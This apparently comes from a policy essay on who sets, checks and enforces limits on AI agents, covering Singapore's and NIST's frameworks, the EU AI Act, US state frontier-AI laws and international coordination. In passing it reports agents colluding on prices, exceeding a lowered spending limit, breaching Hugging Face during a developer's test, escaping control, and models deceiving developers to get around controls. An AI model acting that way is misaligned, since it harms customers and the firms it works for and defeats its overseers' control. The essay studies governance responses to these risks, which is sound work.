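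A company's internal controls are no longer enough when its agent deals with another company. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to the $10,000 she had meant during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A rule that both agents must confirm the terms and their authority before closing would have caught the mistake.

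Collusion is harder to control because the companies that could detect it gain from it. Sellers' pricing agents may each learn, without communicating, that undercutting the others is unprofitable, and customers then pay more. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that the marketplace require every seller to monitor for collusion and also look for suspicious price patterns itself. Voluntary restraint has a similar weakness when agents draw on a shared resource, because a company that holds its agents back leaves more for its rivals. In simulations that Reid and colleagues cite, language-model agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a fishery or pasture quickly, although they could have sustained it.

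On the open internet, agents often lack a verifiable identity. Security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each if those were all the owners. One owner could have dozens of agents praise another of its agents, and they would look like separate satisfied customers to a buyer's agent checking reputations. Technical standards for verifying an agent's owner exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

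A company can still decide how exposed it wants to be. It might restrict the West agent to approved sellers and miss some bargains, or let the agent deal with strangers and treat them all as potentially hostile.

The findings on single companies and agreed rules rest on experiments, known incidents and established practice in other industries. Those on open environments are more speculative, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed some of the failures at scale. "No existing actor" is also a narrower claim than it may seem, because a state could already order companies within its borders to register their agents, but could not make foreign owners do so. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide what the law should require.

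### Voluntary guidance for companies that deploy agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. It issued version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

The framework gives nearly every decision to the organisation that deploys the agent. That organisation should choose suitable uses, set the agent's limits, name the people responsible, test the agent and monitor it after launch. It should also agree with its vendors on who is responsible for what. The May version separates the firms that provide an agent platform from those that build an application on it, because either can introduce a fault.

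IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how freely it can decide how to reach a goal). An agent that follows a detailed procedure but can make payments has little autonomy and a dangerous action-space. A company that relaxes the procedure may not notice that this also makes the payment permission riskier.

The framework sets out four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or observe and audit afterwards. The purchasing company's €10,000 limit is an example of approving only critical steps. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale, and it wants organisations to check that the remaining human approvals are still meaningful.

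For this purpose, the May version adds monitoring of how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are ambiguous, because a head of purchasing who overrules one order in a thousand may have excellent agents or may have stopped checking the orders. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests, which would help to tell the two apart.

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If a company ignores the framework and its agent harms a customer, the company may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

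The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also relies on voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework has four functions, one of which, "govern", covers who is accountable. *Agentic AI Governance Doesn’t Have to Be Complicated* (Glassman, 2026) reports that NIST began an initiative in 2026 that deals partly with the identity and authorisation of agents. Common identity standards would help with the gap that Reid and colleagues found, but they alone do not create a body that people trust to issue credentials.

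### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding and divides authority more finely. Legislators set requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider, the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it to meet those requirements. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can monitor it, override its output and halt it safely, for example with a stop button. Glassman notes that, following an amendment, most of the high-risk duties apply from December 2027.

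The provider usually assesses its own compliance, although some systems need an outside assessment. The provider must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The company that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it. If the company has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

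An agent that buys cartons would probably not count as high-risk, because buying office and packing supplies is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The stop button would then be good practice for the purchasing company but not a legal duty. If the company used the same agent to rank applicants for a warehouse post, the duties for high-risk systems would apply. Because the duties depend on what an agent does, a company that reuses its agents has to keep checking which rules cover them.

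### Illinois, California and New York

The American state laws regulate the firms that train the most powerful models. The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that buys AI systems has no duties under the act, however many agents it runs.

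The developer sets its own limits. From January 2028, it must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as its products, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of the internal risks. Including internal use is helpful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

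The Act makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and nobody else can sue under the Act. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is less than three days' revenue. If following the framework would delay an important release by several weeks, the penalty alone might not deter the developer from breaking it.

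Each year the developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the audit reform. An auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. The audit tests whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

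A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, and most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

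The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. Under this law, OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on whether the agents' conduct met the definition of deception, which lawyers could dispute. Any required report would go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act does not require the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agents entered, though other laws may.

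The Act's operative sections don't give the state power to order a developer to stop training or withdraw a model. A large developer must file an annual disclosure statement to operate in Illinois, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

California's and New York's laws are very similar in scope and substance apart from the audit, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Developers in both states also write their own frameworks and report serious incidents. California gives them 15 days for most reports, and New York gives them 72 hours.

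California has separate rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027 to businesses that use such systems. Glassman points out that the rules define human involvement precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it alongside other information and have the authority to change the decision. A head of purchasing who approves orders without time to read them would not meet that definition.

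| Text | Binding? | Who sets the limits | Who checks | Who must report | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | The organisation that deploys the agent | The same organisation | Nobody | The organisation's staff |
| NIST's framework | No | The organisation that adopts it | The same organisation | Nobody | The organisation's staff |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Legislators, then the provider | Usually the provider | The provider | The people overseeing it, the provider and national authorities |
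| Illinois | Yes, in stages from January 2027 | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | The developer | The developer |
| California and New York frontier laws | Yes | The developer | The developer, with no compulsory outside audit | The developer | The developer |

Glassman argues that the frameworks do not compete, because all of them cover what an agent may do, who answers for it, how to stop it and how to prove all this. That is good advice for a company choosing where to start, but it understates how much the frameworks differ on these points. A European authority can take a system off the market against its provider's wishes, while Illinois can only fine the developer for breaking a promise or failing to report.

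### The American dispute over who should regulate

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country.

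That second description contains the best argument for federal control. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so it may follow the strictest rule everywhere. In the two-region example, the region that prefers a strictness of 2 would then be under a rule of 6 that its citizens had no vote on. It would lose 16, twice the two regions' total loss under a uniform rule of 4. A model's effects also cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence and diplomatic contacts that no state can match.

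The best argument for the states is that they have acted and Congress has not. A single national rule would be better only if Congress passed one that was good enough, and states can try out ideas that Congress could later adopt or reject. Illinois, for example, will test whether annual audits find problems. The patchwork also does little harm while the laws remain so similar. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which suggests that large developers find it acceptable. Their support is weaker evidence about smaller firms, but most of the duties do not apply to those firms.

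The effect of a federal law would depend largely on whether it set a floor or a ceiling. In the example, the lenient region's loss under a federal floor of 3 is 1, while the strict region's loss under a federal ceiling of 3 is 9. Opponents of state regulation usually want something closer to a ceiling, because a floor would still let states set different, stricter rules for developers.

Congress can override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state AI laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. When Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency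 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as essentially a national framework, even without federal action.

The Illinois General Assembly anticipated a federal law and let developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own. The federal standard would have to match Illinois's requirements for incident reports and outside audits, and a developer that broke it would still violate the Illinois Act. This spares developers duplicate paperwork while the state keeps its power to enforce. A federal statute that expressly overrode state laws could also end this arrangement.

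The Illinois Act makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so cities such as Chicago cannot add their own rules. The legislature could argue that a city has little to add on catastrophic risk, but a supporter of federal control could make much the same argument about Illinois.

### Above the state

No international body can order a company to stop an agent. Governments have instead built ways to share information. Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 to work on common methods for testing models. A shared method would let Japan's institute use a test Britain's had run, but each government still decides what to do about the result. More than 30 countries also back the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition warns that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail.

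The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Such talks could help one government warn the other that an agent had escaped control, and could keep the other from mistaking an accident for an attack. The dialogue gives neither government authority over the other's developers. It would be most useful in a case like the Hugging Face breach where the victim and the developer were in different countries and the victim did not know whom to ask.

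Aviation has a stronger arrangement. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries use a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Its standards work because national regulators apply them to airlines they can identify and inspect; the organization does not ground aircraft itself. Agents on the open internet often have no known operator, so a treaty on agents would achieve little until there was a way to identify who runs them.

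### When a promise becomes a duty

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the accord itself. The companies may still keep to it, but it would matter most when keeping it becomes expensive, and they remain free to reinterpret it then.

A voluntary promise can become legally binding in other ways. If a developer copies a commitment from the accord into the framework that Illinois requires, breaking it could lead to a fine. The purchasing company could write parts of Singapore's framework into its contract with an agent vendor and sue if the vendor ignored them. However, laws that enforce a company's own promises give it a reason to promise less.

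### Who answers for agents in practice

Good figures on how companies assign responsibility for their agents are scarce. Glassman cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors in which more than 62 per cent of directors said their boards set aside time to discuss AI. She does not give the sample size, and the association's members may be more interested in governance than other directors. The question also concerned AI in general, so the answers do not show whether anybody at these companies has decided who may switch off a purchasing agent, for example.

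For their account of industry practice, Reid and colleagues consulted a small selection of firms, and they thank ten people by name. IMDA heard from more companies, but those companies were giving feedback on the first version of its framework, not answering a survey. Both sources show what problems companies have met, but not how common those problems are. Researchers could get better evidence by asking a random sample of companies that use agents to name the person responsible for one particular agent, and then asking that person whether they knew they were responsible.

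One of Glassman's clients would have failed such a test. The company gave a customer service agent a generous budget for credits but no single owner, and the credits crept up for weeks because each team thought another was watching. A named owner, a ceiling and a weekly report solved the problem. Glassman is describing her own success as an adviser, so her account is weak evidence for the remedy, but the fault is plausible.

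Laws and frameworks can establish that someone is responsible, which is what this company lacked, but their existence is poor evidence that the responsible person will know enough to act. In the Medicare case, more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the access, so a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer learns the facts would not have shortened that part.

The power to stop an agent can fail in the same way. Glassman recommends testing the off switch before launch. As a drill, the purchasing company could tell the head of purchasing at an ordinary moment that the East agent was paying a fictitious supplier, and count how many more orders the agent placed before she stopped it.
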